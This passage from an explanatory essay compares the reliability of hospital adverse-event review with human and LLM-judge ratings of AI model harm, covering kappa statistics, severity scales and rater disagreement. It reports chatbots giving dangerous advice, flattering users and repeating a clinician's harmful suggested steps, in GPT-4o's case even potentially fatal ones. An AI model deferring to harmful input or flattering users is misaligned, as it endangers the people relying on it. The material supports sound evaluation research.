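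Experienced users of the tool also reviewed a tenth of the records. Measured against their findings, the hospital teams had a sensitivity of 49 percent and the outside teams 34 percent. Both had a specificity of at least 93 percent, so they mostly erred by missing harm.

Sharek and colleagues concluded that the tool is good enough to track rates over time. A team that misses half of the harm can still detect a rise or fall, but only if it keeps missing the same share. A hospital that switched from outside reviewers to its own staff would find about 1.4 times as many of the true events, so its care would seem to have become more dangerous.

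*Measurement of patient safety* (Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies of how consistently reviewers find adverse events. The average kappa was 0.65 for the trigger tool and 0.55 for the Harvard method, and the difference was not statistically significant. Kappas for the trigger tool ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. The averages may be too high, because researchers who find poor agreement may be less likely to publish. Most of the studies left out the four counts behind their kappas, so Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues could not calculate how often a second reviewer confirmed an adverse event that the first had found.

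Many of these kappas cover only the physicians' stage of the review, but reviewers also disagree earlier, when nurses decide which records the physicians will see. In *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*, two rounds of screening had a kappa of 0.50 on whether a record contained any trigger. Nurses and physicians may also judge the same record differently. AHRQ's *Health Care Quality* describes a study in which their agreement on complications was only fair to moderate.

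### When reviewers talk it over

Reviewers can try to resolve disagreements by discussing their findings. At Maastricht University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, a committee of specialists discusses the records of patients who died in the hospital. A member with the relevant expertise studies each record and presents it at a meeting of at least four members. The committee consults the doctors who treated the patient before deciding whether there was an adverse event.

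Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had a committee review 50 randomly chosen patient records from 2013 to 2015 a second time, without access to its earlier findings. The committee found adverse events in 25 records the first time and 28 the second, and 22 records were in both groups, giving a kappa of 0.64. Agreement was similar whether the same member or a different one presented the case, although these groups were small. The committee was much less consistent about whether a harm could have been prevented, with a kappa of 0.32.

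A kappa of 0.64 is good for this field, but it was easier to reach because half of the records in the sample contained an adverse event. Equally skilled reviewers tend to have a higher kappa when harm is that common.

Klein and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which discussion barely improved the reliability of ratings. Thirteen physicians reviewed 95 records of patients with dangerous laboratory results, such as very high potassium, and rated the extent to which medical care had caused those results. They then discussed each record in pairs and rated it again. The experimenters measured reliability on a scale where 1 would mean that all variation in the ratings came from differences between cases.

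Reliability rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between physicians from different pairs. A hospital that checked agreement within its pairs would have seen a big improvement, even though a record's rating still depended almost as much as before on which pair reviewed it.

This can happen because reviewers settle disagreements in different ways. Sometimes one reviewer has missed a fact, such as a blood test late in the record, and the other points it out. Any pair that notices the test should move toward the same answer, so agreement should rise between pairs as well as within them. Other times, both reviewers know the facts but disagree about how much evidence is enough, and one of them gives way.

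Suppose a woman's kidneys fail while she is taking digoxin, a heart drug, and the drug builds up to a toxic level. After discussing the case, one pair of physicians blames the dose, while another pair blames the kidney disease. The physicians within each pair agree perfectly, but only the first pair records an adverse event. In the experiment, agreement between pairs improved only slightly, which suggests that the physicians were mostly settling disagreements like this one and seldom correcting oversights.

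Even before they discussed a record, physicians in the same pair agreed more with each other than with physicians outside the pair. They had probably picked up each other's habits while reviewing earlier records.

Klein and colleagues note that the Maastricht committee had the same members in both rounds. Their study therefore shows that a committee can agree with its own earlier judgments, but not whether a committee at another hospital would have agreed with them. *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* tested both kinds of agreement. An expert team re-read the records of 25 patients after a year, and its new judgments of whether a drug had harmed the patient agreed with its earlier ones with a kappa of 0.74. Kappa between different raters was 0.24, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true value could be zero.

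Agreement after discussion can be misleading, because initial agreement is a much better guide to what a new reviewer would find. *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico...* (2026) reports both. A nurse independently checked 35 records from a trigger tool study. The reviewers initially agreed on 30 of them (kappa = 0.59) and reached consensus on all 35 after a closer review.

### Small teams, training and experience

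Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues expected better agreement in studies with fewer, more experienced and better trained reviewers. They compared the average kappa across 20 studies, although only 13 reported how much training the reviewers had.

| | Lowest group | Middle group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | 5 or fewer: 0.80 | 6 to 20: 0.52 | More than 20: 0.54 |
| Records per reviewer | Under 100: 0.71 | 100 to 300: 0.51 | Over 300: 0.53 |
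| Length of training | Under 1 day: 0.53 | 1 day: 0.56 | Over 1 day: 0.57 |

Only the number of reviewers made a statistically significant difference to agreement. Training doesn't explain the small teams' high agreement, since they had a median of 6 hours, compared with 16 hours for the middle group. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues suggest that people in a small team work more closely together and develop a shared idea of what counts as harm.

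If they are right, a small team may have the same weakness as a pair that talks until it agrees. Its members may share an idea of harm that differs from another team's, and a high kappa within each team would not reveal the difference. Giving both teams some of the same records would. This matters less to a hospital that only wants to track its own rate, because it can keep the same small team for years. But two AI companies that each use a close-knit group of raters could both report excellent agreement and still have harm rates that can't be compared.

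The evidence on whether experienced reviewers agree more is mixed. In New York, physicians who had reviewed more records tended to agree more. In the table above, however, the studies with the fewest records per reviewer had the highest kappa. Those studies also differed in their patients, methods and aims, so the table can't isolate the effect of experience.

These comparisons provide limited evidence about training because nobody randomly assigned reviewers to a short or a long course. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues cite other research in which training improved review teams' work. Still, all 30 of Forster's physicians had standardized training, and their rates ranged from 7 to 68 percent. An extra day of instruction seems unlikely to close a gap that large. Forster and colleagues propose testing candidates on practice cases and choosing reviewers partly by how well they agree with their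 colleagues. This would raise kappa, but it could also screen out a physician who notices harm that the others overlook.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. If a patient falls at night and nobody writes it down, every reviewer who relies on the record will miss the fall. Reviewers can also share a mistaken belief about what a drug does, and a committee with that belief will make the same error each time it reviews the case.

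To measure how accurate record review is, researchers would need to compare it with a better source of truth. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues suggest autopsies, clinical registries or direct observation of care, but they found no studies that had used any of these to test the Harvard method or the trigger tool. They called this "alarming", given how widely people treat record review as the best way to measure harm. Ten years later, *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the gold standard for research on adverse events. It may well be the best method available, but we can't infer from that how much harm it misses.

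The sensitivities and specificities in these studies have the same limitation, because they depend on reviewers' judgments, which can be wrong. Sharek and colleagues compared their teams with experienced reviewers, who may have missed harm themselves. Forster and colleagues had no outside standard, so they used a model to estimate the correct answers from the physicians' ratings. If 25 of the 30 physicians had failed to recognize a drug's side effect and five had spotted it, the model would have counted the five correct ratings as errors.

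## How reliable are human ratings of model harm?

People who rate AI outputs for harm have as much trouble agreeing as hospital reviewers do. Most of the hospital kappas for adverse events fell between about 0.25 and 0.65. Agreement figures for AI harm range from below 0.1 to about 0.8, depending on the raters, what they rate and which statistic the researchers choose.

Five studies show the range of research on human ratings of model harm. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review ChatGPT's responses in serious mental health situations. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied harm to people with disabilities. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) used prompts that testers had written to provoke harmful responses. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had three psychiatrists score the same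 mental health responses. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested whether clinicians agree on how well chatbots deal with suicidal users.

The table below uses two statistics related to kappa. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it works for any number of raters and can count a small difference between ratings as less of a disagreement than a large one. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses rather than from raters or noise. For both, 1 means perfect agreement.

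| Study | Who rated | What they rated | Items | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Whether a response was desirable | More than 1,800 responses | Raw agreement | 71 to 77% |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 people with experience of disability | Harmfulness of prompts, from 1 to 5 | 175 prompts | Alpha | 0.63 |
| Kim and colleagues | The same 4 people | Severity of prompts, in three grades | 175 prompts | Alpha | 0.43 to 0.56 |
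| Kim and colleagues | 2 of the 4 for each response | Whether a response was harmful | 525 responses | Average kappa | 0.31 |
| Van Doren and Ford | 17 trained annotators | Harmfulness of responses, from 1 to 5 | 2,904 responses | Alpha | 0.80 overall, 0.53 to 0.82 by model |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Eight aspects of safety and quality | 360 responses | Intraclass correlation | 0.09 to 0.30 |
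| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Clinicians | Handling of suicide risk | About 90 conversations | Inter-rater reliability | About 0.77 |

### What 74 percent agreement can mean

OpenAI's figure can't be compared with a kappa of 0.31 because OpenAI published the raw percentage of cases on which clinicians agreed, whereas kappa corrects for chance agreement.

Suppose two clinicians agree on 74 percent of responses, the middle of OpenAI's range. Kappa is 0.48 if each judges half of the responses undesirable, 0.19 if each judges 20 percent undesirable, and about zero at 15 percent. Readers can't tell which value is closest without knowing how often each clinician judged a response undesirable. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the review, so those judgments may have been common enough to keep kappa well above zero.

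DisaBench provides a real example. Its annotators agreed on 72.8 percent of responses, which is inside OpenAI's range, and their average kappa was 0.31.

OpenAI's clinicians also judged whether a response was desirable, which isn't the same as whether it was harmless. A cold or long-winded answer may be undesirable without hurting anyone.

### 525 responses about disability

Kim and colleagues at Microsoft worked with people with disabilities to develop DisaBench, a set of 175 prompts. Some are hostile, such as a request for reasons people with visual impairments should not vote. Nearly half are ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. In its answer, one model told a blind user to touch the hot pan.

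All four annotators first rated the prompts. Their alpha of 0.63 for harmfulness is fairly good, but it measures agreement about the prompts, not the models' answers. Even here they used the scale differently, with median ratings from 2 to 4. If researchers counted every prompt rated 4 or 5 as harmful, they would count at least half of the prompts using one annotator's ratings and at most half using another's. But the annotators ranked the 12 categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. A developer could trust their ratings to show which categories are worst, but not how many items are above a fixed threshold.

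Agreement about the models' responses was much lower. Two annotators labeled each response as harmful or safe, and kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. They agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping. For pity, kappa was only 0.09, and for erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters, it was 0.18. Similarly, in New York hospitals, physicians agreed much more about wound infections than about missed diagnoses.

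The annotators disagreed on 143 of the 525 responses, so the harm rate depends on how those 143 are counted. The first and last rows of this table are calculated from the published figures.

| Treatment of disputed responses | Harmful responses | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| Let a fifth rater decide | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
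| Count them as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

Leaving out disputed responses lowered the measured rate of harm. The fifth rater found harm in 57 of the 143 disputed responses, or 40 percent, more than twice the rate among the responses the annotators agreed on. People seldom disagree about plainly safe answers, so a disputed response is more likely than most to be harmful.

Even 23.6 percent may be too low. The fifth rater was an expert in testing AI systems but had no personal experience of disability. According to Kim and colleagues, this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the harm. The study had only one person in this role, and a different person could have produced a different rate.

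### Seventeen raters and an alpha of 0.80

Van Doren and Ford reported the highest agreement in the table. Their testers wrote 726 prompts that asked for help with illegal or unethical acts or with disinformation, and gave each prompt to four models. Seventeen annotators rated the responses from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful" without knowing which model had produced them. Each response received about 16 ratings.

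Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.82 for GPT-4o, 0.79 for Qwen VL Plus, 0.69 for Pixtral 12B and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The annotators agreed least about Claude, which gave the fewest harmful responses. Van Doren and Ford suggest that agreement was low because Claude refused so often. Annotators had to mark whether each harmless response was a refusal, and more than half of their disagreements about Claude were about that rather than about harm.

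Like kappa, alpha tends to be low when almost every response is harmless, because the disagreement expected by chance is then so small that a few minor differences of opinion can amount to most of it.

For the same reason, the overall alpha of 0.80 partly reflects the choice of models. Pixtral gave harmful responses to most prompts and Claude to few, so annotators had many easy distinctions to make. If the study had included only cautious models, the same annotators would probably have had a lower alpha.

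In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) later added four newer models and calculated three measures of agreement for each of the eight models. One was Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit for ratings that nearly match and is less sensitive than alpha when one rating dominates. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
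|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 has the highest AC2 of the eight models and the second-lowest alpha. A developer could use the same ratings to report agreement of 0.96 or 0.28. (Exact agreement for Claude is surprisingly low when 89 percent of the ratings were "not at all harmful," probably because the researchers treated refusals as a separate rating.)

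The rarity of harm alone doesn't explain the low alphas, because most of GPT-4o's responses were harmless too. But GPT-4o's harmful responses were often severe, and about 9 percent of its ratings were "very" or "extremely" harmful. GPT-5 had more "mildly harmful" ratings, and raters often disagree about whether a mild harm counts as harm. Raters may therefore look less reliable on one model because its responses are harder to judge.

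The two papers also give different alphas for the same older models, such as 0.53 and 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, although both count 47,408 ratings of those models. The calculation method probably changed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement together, so that readers can distinguish real disagreement from the effect of a lopsided sample.

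Annotators can agree closely overall and still differ in how readily they call a response harmful. Van Doren and Ford used a statistical model to estimate the size of these differences. For a response that an average annotator has a 20 percent chance of calling harmful, they estimate that the chance is about 33 percent for a fairly strict annotator (one standard deviation above average) and about 11 percent for an equally lenient one. These differences largely average out across 16 ratings per response, but not when a company pays for only one.

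### Three psychiatrists

Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than trained annotators do. Jafari and colleagues had four models respond to invented messages from users with conditions ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts. Three psychiatrists scored the 360 responses using the same instructions and scoring guide. The highest intraclass correlation was 0.30, so at least 70 percent of the variation in scores came from the psychiatrists or noise rather than the responses.

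Raters disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage, and least about ADHD. Some raters consistently gave higher scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. On one of the eight aspects, they agreed less than chance would predict (alpha = −0.20).

In interviews with the researchers, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the patient engaged, and another gave more weight to culture. Suppose a chatbot answers a suicidal user with a hotline number and little else. A psychiatrist who prioritizes safety might approve, while one who prioritizes engagement might fear that the user will close the chat and talk to nobody.

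The clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* also rated conversations about suicide, with a reliability of about 0.77. They used a few categories, such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm," and answered separate questions about the chatbot's behavior, such as whether it stayed within the proper limits of an AI. It could violate those limits by describing suicide methods or diagnosing the user. Narrower questions may explain much of the difference in reliability between the studies.

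The 0.77 may also be high partly because the researchers pooled the ratings for all of the questions. If chatbots usually do well on one question and badly on another, pooling the questions adds easy distinctions, as pooling very different models does. The estimates for single questions varied and were less certain.

### Guidelines, practice and yes-or-no questions

In *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, mostly at Google, tested several ways to raise agreement between raters. The raters judged answers from an assistant that explains Fitbit users' health data.

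Written guidelines had the biggest effect on agreement between raters. They contained specific questions, definitions, and examples of good and bad answers. Median alpha was 0.75 with guidelines and 0.05 without, so raters without guidelines agreed barely more than they would by chance.

In another experiment, the researchers randomly assigned raters to three kinds of preparation. Median alpha was 0.22 for raters who had only guidelines, 0.32 for those who also read a training document with worked examples, and 0.80 for those who also took practice tests with immediate feedback.

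The size of these effects is uncertain. Raters with guidelines had a median alpha of 0.75 in the first experiment and 0.22 in the second. The comparison of training methods used only 15 values of alpha. Both kinds of training were significantly better than none, but the difference between them was not statistically significant, even though their median alphas were 0.32 and 0.80.

These raters also had no specialist knowledge, and they rated qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and relevance rather than harm. Winslow and colleagues left safety to 15 physicians and scientists, who still had to settle some disagreements by discussion. Clear guidelines and practice probably help with harm ratings too, but the experiments can't show how much, and Forster's physicians disagreed widely even after standardized training.

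Researchers often recommend yes-or-no questions over graded scales because they are easier to answer consistently. Winslow and colleagues found a median alpha of 0.28 for yes-or-no questions and 0.21 for graded ones, a small advantage that could have been due to chance. In DisaBench, the yes-or-no labels had the lowest agreement. This isn't a fair test of the format, because those labels concerned responses while the graded ratings concerned prompts. But it shows that people with different ideas of harm can find it hard to agree on a yes-or-no question.

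### When raters agree on too little

The easiest way to raise agreement between raters is to ask them a narrower question. If a company had raters check only whether a response to a suicidal user includes a crisis hotline, they would agree almost every time. But the resulting harm rate would be nearly useless, because a response that gave the number and then described a lethal method would pass, while one that persuaded the user to wake her sister for help would fail.

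Kim and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool and a hate-speech classifier on the model responses in DisaBench. The moderation tool caught only 1 percent of the responses that annotators had labeled harmful, and the classifier caught only 2 percent. Everything they caught was stereotyping. Both tools are built to find things like hatred and threats, but much of the harm was in polite responses. For example, when a user who was afraid to leave the house asked what could go wrong outside, a model supplied a thorough list. Human raters using a rubric about toxic language could have agreed with each other and still missed nearly all of this harm.

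However, low agreement doesn't show that a broad rubric is right. Kim and colleagues argue that their guidelines were clear because they produced good agreement on physical harm, and attribute the disagreement over pity to a real dispute among people with disabilities. That is plausible, but the guidelines may have been less clear about pity than about physical harm. Asking the annotators to explain some of their disputed labels would help show whether they disagreed about pity itself or interpreted the guidelines differently. The two Hausa graders' disagreement turned out to come from instructions that allowed two readings.

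A developer who uses a narrow rubric can check what it misses by asking experts who haven't seen the rubric to read a random sample of the responses that passed and mark any they consider harmful. If the experts find many, the raters have been agreeing about something other than harm. The developer can then add questions about what the experts found, even if this lowers the overall alpha, and report agreement for each question.

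### Should researchers average out disagreement?

A growing number of researchers object to the usual practice of treating disagreement between raters as noise and removing it with an average or a majority vote, because this discards information. Jafari and colleagues trace part of the argument to the DICES dataset, an earlier collection of safety ratings in which raters' demographic characteristics systematically predicted how they disagreed. They argue that expertise doesn't eliminate such differences, because professionals follow different schools of thought.

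In DisaBench, each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories of harm that matched their own disability. If people who live with a disability notice harms that others miss, then letting a majority vote overrule them makes the measurement worse.

A majority vote can hide nearly all such harms, even when the pool of raters is perfectly representative. About 16 percent of the world's population has a significant disability. If a company assigned five raters to each response at random from the general population, at least three of them would be disabled only about 3 percent of the time. The majority would therefore miss about 97 percent of the harms that every disabled rater recognizes and nobody else does.

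Averaging scores also hides disagreement between raters. If three psychiatrists score a response 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3, the same as if all three had given it a 3, even though one of them may think the response could get someone killed.

The argument for keeping disagreement between raters has limits. Some disagreements come from a mistake rather than a difference in perspective, as when one rater says that a drug dose is safe and another looks it up and finds that it is lethal. Developers also have to make a single decision on questions such as whether to release a model, even when raters disagree.

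These studies are also too small to show that the disagreements are between groups rather than individuals. Jafari and colleagues had one psychiatrist for each approach, and Kim and colleagues had four annotators, so neither study could separate a group's view from one person's habits. Forster and colleagues had 30 physicians, whose ratings differed greatly, but found no background trait that explained the differences.

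Larger studies could settle whether groups of raters really judge harm differently by recruiting many raters from each group and asking some of them to rate the same responses again later. If raters often change their ratings the second time, much of the disagreement is noise. If their ratings stay the same and they agree more with their own group than with outsiders, the group probably does judge harm differently.

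When groups of raters differ in how often they find harm, researchers should publish a harm rate for each group as well as a combined one. Suppose raters without a disability find harm in 5 percent of responses and disabled raters find it in 20 percent. The population average would be about 7 percent, which wouldn't show that disabled raters found harm four times as often.

### Language models as judges

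Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use LLM judges, which they usually validate by comparing the judges' ratings with people's. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes this process for chatbots that talk to users with psychosis. The researchers wrote criteria with psychologists and psychiatrists, measured how well human raters agreed when using the criteria, and created a set of consensus labels for testing the judge. Winslow and colleagues recommend splitting such labels into one set for improving the judge's instructions and another for a final test, because a judge will look better than it is on examples used to adjust it.

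The results vary a great deal. In the table below, each judge is compared with people or with another automated judge.

This section draws on three studies not discussed earlier. *IndicSafe* (2026) tests the safety of models in South Asian languages. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) looks for harm in simulated counseling sessions. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026), models diagnose eye diseases and recommend treatment.

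| Study | Judge | Compared with | Items | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | GPT-4o | Clinicians | About 90 conversations | Inter-rater reliability | 0.76 |
| *IndicSafe* | GPT-4o | 18 bilingual annotators | 3,000 responses | Average kappa | 0.64 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 2 experts | 100 dialogues | Kappa | 0.33 to 0.39 |
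| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 63 to 579 per model | Raw agreement | 41 to 62% |
| Misaghi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | o4-mini | 1,500 responses | Kappa | 0.60 for presence of harm, 0.37 for severity |

The fairest standard for an AI judge is how well people agree with each other. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, adding GPT-4o as another rater changed reliability by only 0.01, so on this measure it was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with one another. Agreement among human raters was only 0.31 on the DisaBench responses, so matching it would be a much weaker reason to trust a judge.

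Lee and colleagues describe their judge's agreement with the experts as strong, because it matched them on 78 to 87 percent of dialogues. The low kappas are more informative than these percentages. The published figures imply that one expert found harm in 82 of 91 usable dialogues. The judge flagged 75 of those, but it also flagged five of the nine that the expert considered harmless. A judge that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with this expert 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the judge in the study.

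The other expert was more lenient and considered 23 of 90 dialogues harmless, but the judge flagged 14 of those 23. The judge was good at catching harm, but it often flagged harmless dialogues too. This matters little in a test set of mostly harmful dialogues, but in ordinary use, where nearly all conversations are harmless, it would produce a great many false alarms. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small, older model, and a newer one might do better.

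Lee and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge the counselors' responses again to check whether GPT-4o-mini had favored OpenAI's models. They found no sign that it had. But the two judges agreed on only 41 to 62 percent of responses, depending on which model had played the counselor, so the choice of judge could easily change the measured harm rate.

Misaghi and colleagues had two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and o4-mini, grade the same 1,500 responses against answers written by eye specialists. Claude Opus 4.6 found harm in 22.5 percent of the responses from the strongest group of commercial models, while o4-mini found it in 33.2 percent.

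The judges agreed very well on whether a diagnosis was correct (kappa = 0.86), less well on whether a response was harmful (0.60), and poorly on how severe the harm was (0.37). Judges can check a diagnosis against a reference answer, but to grade severity they have to imagine what would happen to the patient. The 0.60 may overstate how well they agreed about harm, because their instructions counted a wrong diagnosis as harmful, so some of that agreement was about diagnosis.

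Disagreement between judges doesn't always change a study's conclusion. Both of Misaghi's judges found less harm when several models discussed a case than when one model worked alone. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, reports kappas of 0.47 and 0.48 between pairs of automated judges, but its overall trends were similar whichever judge the researchers used.

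Two LLM judges can also agree because they share a blind spot, so they are not a substitute for people. Agreement between a model and people can mislead too, if both follow the same narrow instructions. The annotators for *IndicSafe* followed guidelines that closely matched GPT-4o's. The kappa of 0.64 between them and the model shows that GPT-4o applied those guidelines much as people did, but not that the guidelines covered every important harm.

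Developers also can't assume that LLM judges always err in the same direction. GPT-4o-mini flagged too much in Lee's test, while *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that judges gave mental health responses higher scores than people did. A developer who switches to a new judge, or uses an old one on a new kind of conversation, needs new human labels to find out in which direction it errs.

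## How should the severity of a harm be graded?

Minor harms are far more common than serious ones, so a rate that counts all harms equally mostly reflects minor harms. A severity scale sorts harms into ordered grades so that readers can see the serious ones separately.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), a field study from Carnegie Mellon University, used a browser extension that sends each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to a second language model. That model checks for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery, overconfidence, invented facts and dangerous content. The researchers built the extension and ran it for two weeks with 45 people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. In the first week, it recorded its findings without showing them to anyone.

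It flagged 335 of 520 conversations that week, or 64.4 percent, but 94.5 percent of the flagged responses were of low severity. The most common problem among those was a possible invented fact.

In the second week, users could see the flags. The percentages in the last row of this table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses checked | 3,171 | 3,503 |
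| Flagged at any severity | 1,371 (43.2%) | 1,537 (43.9%) |
| Flagged as high severity | 75 (2.4%) | 133 (3.8%) |

The overall rate barely changed, while the rate of high-severity flags rose by about 60 percent. The same concern often triggered flags on several responses in a row, so a few unusual conversations could account for the increase, and the chatbots may not have become more dangerous. Still, a developer who tracked only the overall rate would have seen no reason to investigate.

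The same is true of hospital figures. *Mapping the prevalence and nature of drug related problems among hospitalised children* describes a study that found 136 mild drug reactions, 85 moderate ones and 2 severe ones. If the number of severe reactions had doubled, the total would have risen by less than 1 percent.

Elangovan and colleagues used two grades, and reserved "high" for an immediate and material threat to someone's safety, security or wellbeing. Everything else was "low," from mild flattery to bad advice that takes months to do damage. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide fell ill after three months, so a model using these definitions might well have graded that advice as low.

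### What the medical scales grade

Hospitals have several severity scales, and they don't all grade the same thing. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) each have one, and the Harvard researchers had their own. The Global Trigger Tool took its categories from a fourth, the NCC MERP index of medication errors, which is named after the council that maintains it.

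| Scale | Grades | What decides the grade |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | None, mild, moderate, severe, death | Symptoms, loss of function and treatment needed, taken together |
| AHRQ Harm Scale | None, mild, moderate, severe, death | Effect on the patient's functioning and quality of life, with duration rated separately |
| NCC MERP index | E to I for harm, A to D for errors without harm | Whether the harm is permanent, and what care it made necessary |
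| Harvard | From recovery within a month to permanent disability and death | Time to recovery, then degree of lasting disability |

Two scales can rank the same injuries in opposite orders. Suppose an antibiotic makes a man's throat swell shut. Doctors put in a breathing tube, and three days later he goes home well. Suppose also that a surgeon nicks a woman's nerve, leaving her with a permanently numb fingertip that needs no treatment. On the NCC MERP index, the man's injury is an H because he needed help to stay alive, which is worse than the woman's G for permanent harm. The Harvard scale ranks her injury as worse because it is a permanent disability, while his gets the lowest grade because he recovered within a month.

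Neither order is wrong, because a hospital planning its intensive care beds needs to know about the man, while an insurer paying for lifelong disability needs to know about the woman. Griffey and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name the scale they used, report any changes to it, and explain what it grades, such as lost function or the use of hospital resources.

### Agreement is best for death and worst for mild harm

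*Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events* tested the AHRQ scale with nine clinicians (physicians, nurses and pharmacists) who had different amounts of experience. After standardized training, all nine rated the same 400 cases, 50 for each of eight types of event, such as falls, infections and medication errors.

The clinicians' kappa was 0.51, calculated with a version of kappa that assumes raters would pick every grade equally often by chance. With five grades, chance agreement would be 20 percent, and a kappa of 0.51 would mean that two clinicians chose the same grade about 61 percent of the time. This version doesn't drop when one grade is rare, so it isn't directly comparable with most of the kappas in earlier sections.

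Agreement was good for infections but only fair for medication errors and blood transfusions. More experienced raters were not consistently more reliable. The clinicians agreed most when the patient had died and least when the harm was mild. That is what one would expect, since nobody has to judge whether a dead patient is dead, but someone has to decide whether a day of nausea is a mild harm or none at all. (Agreeing that a patient died is also much easier than agreeing that care was the cause.)

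The boundary between mild harm and no harm is a problem because mild harms make up most of the total and raters grade them least consistently. A team that excludes mild harms will report a lower total, but probably a more reproducible one.

Averaging the grades of several raters is more reliable than using one rater. The same researchers projected a reliability of 0.85 for the average of more than two raters. This is much higher than the kappa of 0.51 partly because kappa usually counts "mild" against "moderate" as a full disagreement, whereas an average is reliable as long as raters put the cases in roughly the same order. The cases also ranged from no harm to death, so many were easy to tell apart.

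Hospitals seldom have three trained raters for every report. In *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system* (2015), nurses at a cancer center scored ten scenarios with two versions of the AHRQ scale. Their scores were so inconsistent that the researchers doubted whether the hospital's reporting system gave an accurate picture of severity. Severity is also hard to grade consistently in AI outputs, as the DisaBench annotators and the LLM judges of advice on eye disease showed.

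### Actual and potential severity

All four medical scales are designed for raters who know what happened to the patient. Most raters of AI outputs don't know what happened to the user, so they have to grade potential severity, meaning how bad the result could be if someone acted on the output.

Ambulance services have a similar problem, because their crews hand patients over after a short time and their records stop there. In *Retrospective identification of medication related adverse events in the emergency medical services*, reviewers sorted cases into three groups: evidence of harm, potential for harm, and no adverse event. *Application of the emergency medical services trigger tool to measure adverse events* altered one category of the NCC MERP index to include cases where nobody could tell whether the patient had been harmed. Developers could copy either solution, which would at least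 show readers that nearly all their cases belong in the "potential" group.

Potential severity, unlike actual severity, also needs a rule for which possible result to grade. Suppose 100 people describe the same chest pain to a chatbot, which tells them all to lie down and rest. Ninety-seven have a pulled muscle and three are having a heart attack. A rater who grades the most likely result will record no harm, and one who grades the worst plausible result will record a death. Both have followed an instruction to "rate the potential severity." A safer approach is to ask raters how bad the result could be and how likely that result is, and to publish both answers.

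We can still learn a lot about a model by grading potential severity. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models 61 published medical cases, along with notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis. The notes recommended plausible but harmful next steps. Expert clinicians had used the WHO grades to rate how much harm each step could do, and the researchers measured how often the models repeated these steps.

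| Potential harm of the step | Repeated by GPT-4o | Repeated by GPT-5 (high reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8% | 59.3% |
| Moderate | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| Severe | 90.2% | 37.7% |
| Death | 77.8% | 25.9% |

GPT-5 repeated harmful advice less often as the potential harm became more severe, while GPT-4o repeated even potentially fatal advice more than three-quarters of the time. A single rate for all harmful steps would have shown that GPT-5 was better, but not that the gap was widest for the most dangerous steps. Both models are now old, and 14 of the 21 model settings in the study showed the same steady decline as GPT-5.

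### How NOHARM grades medical advice

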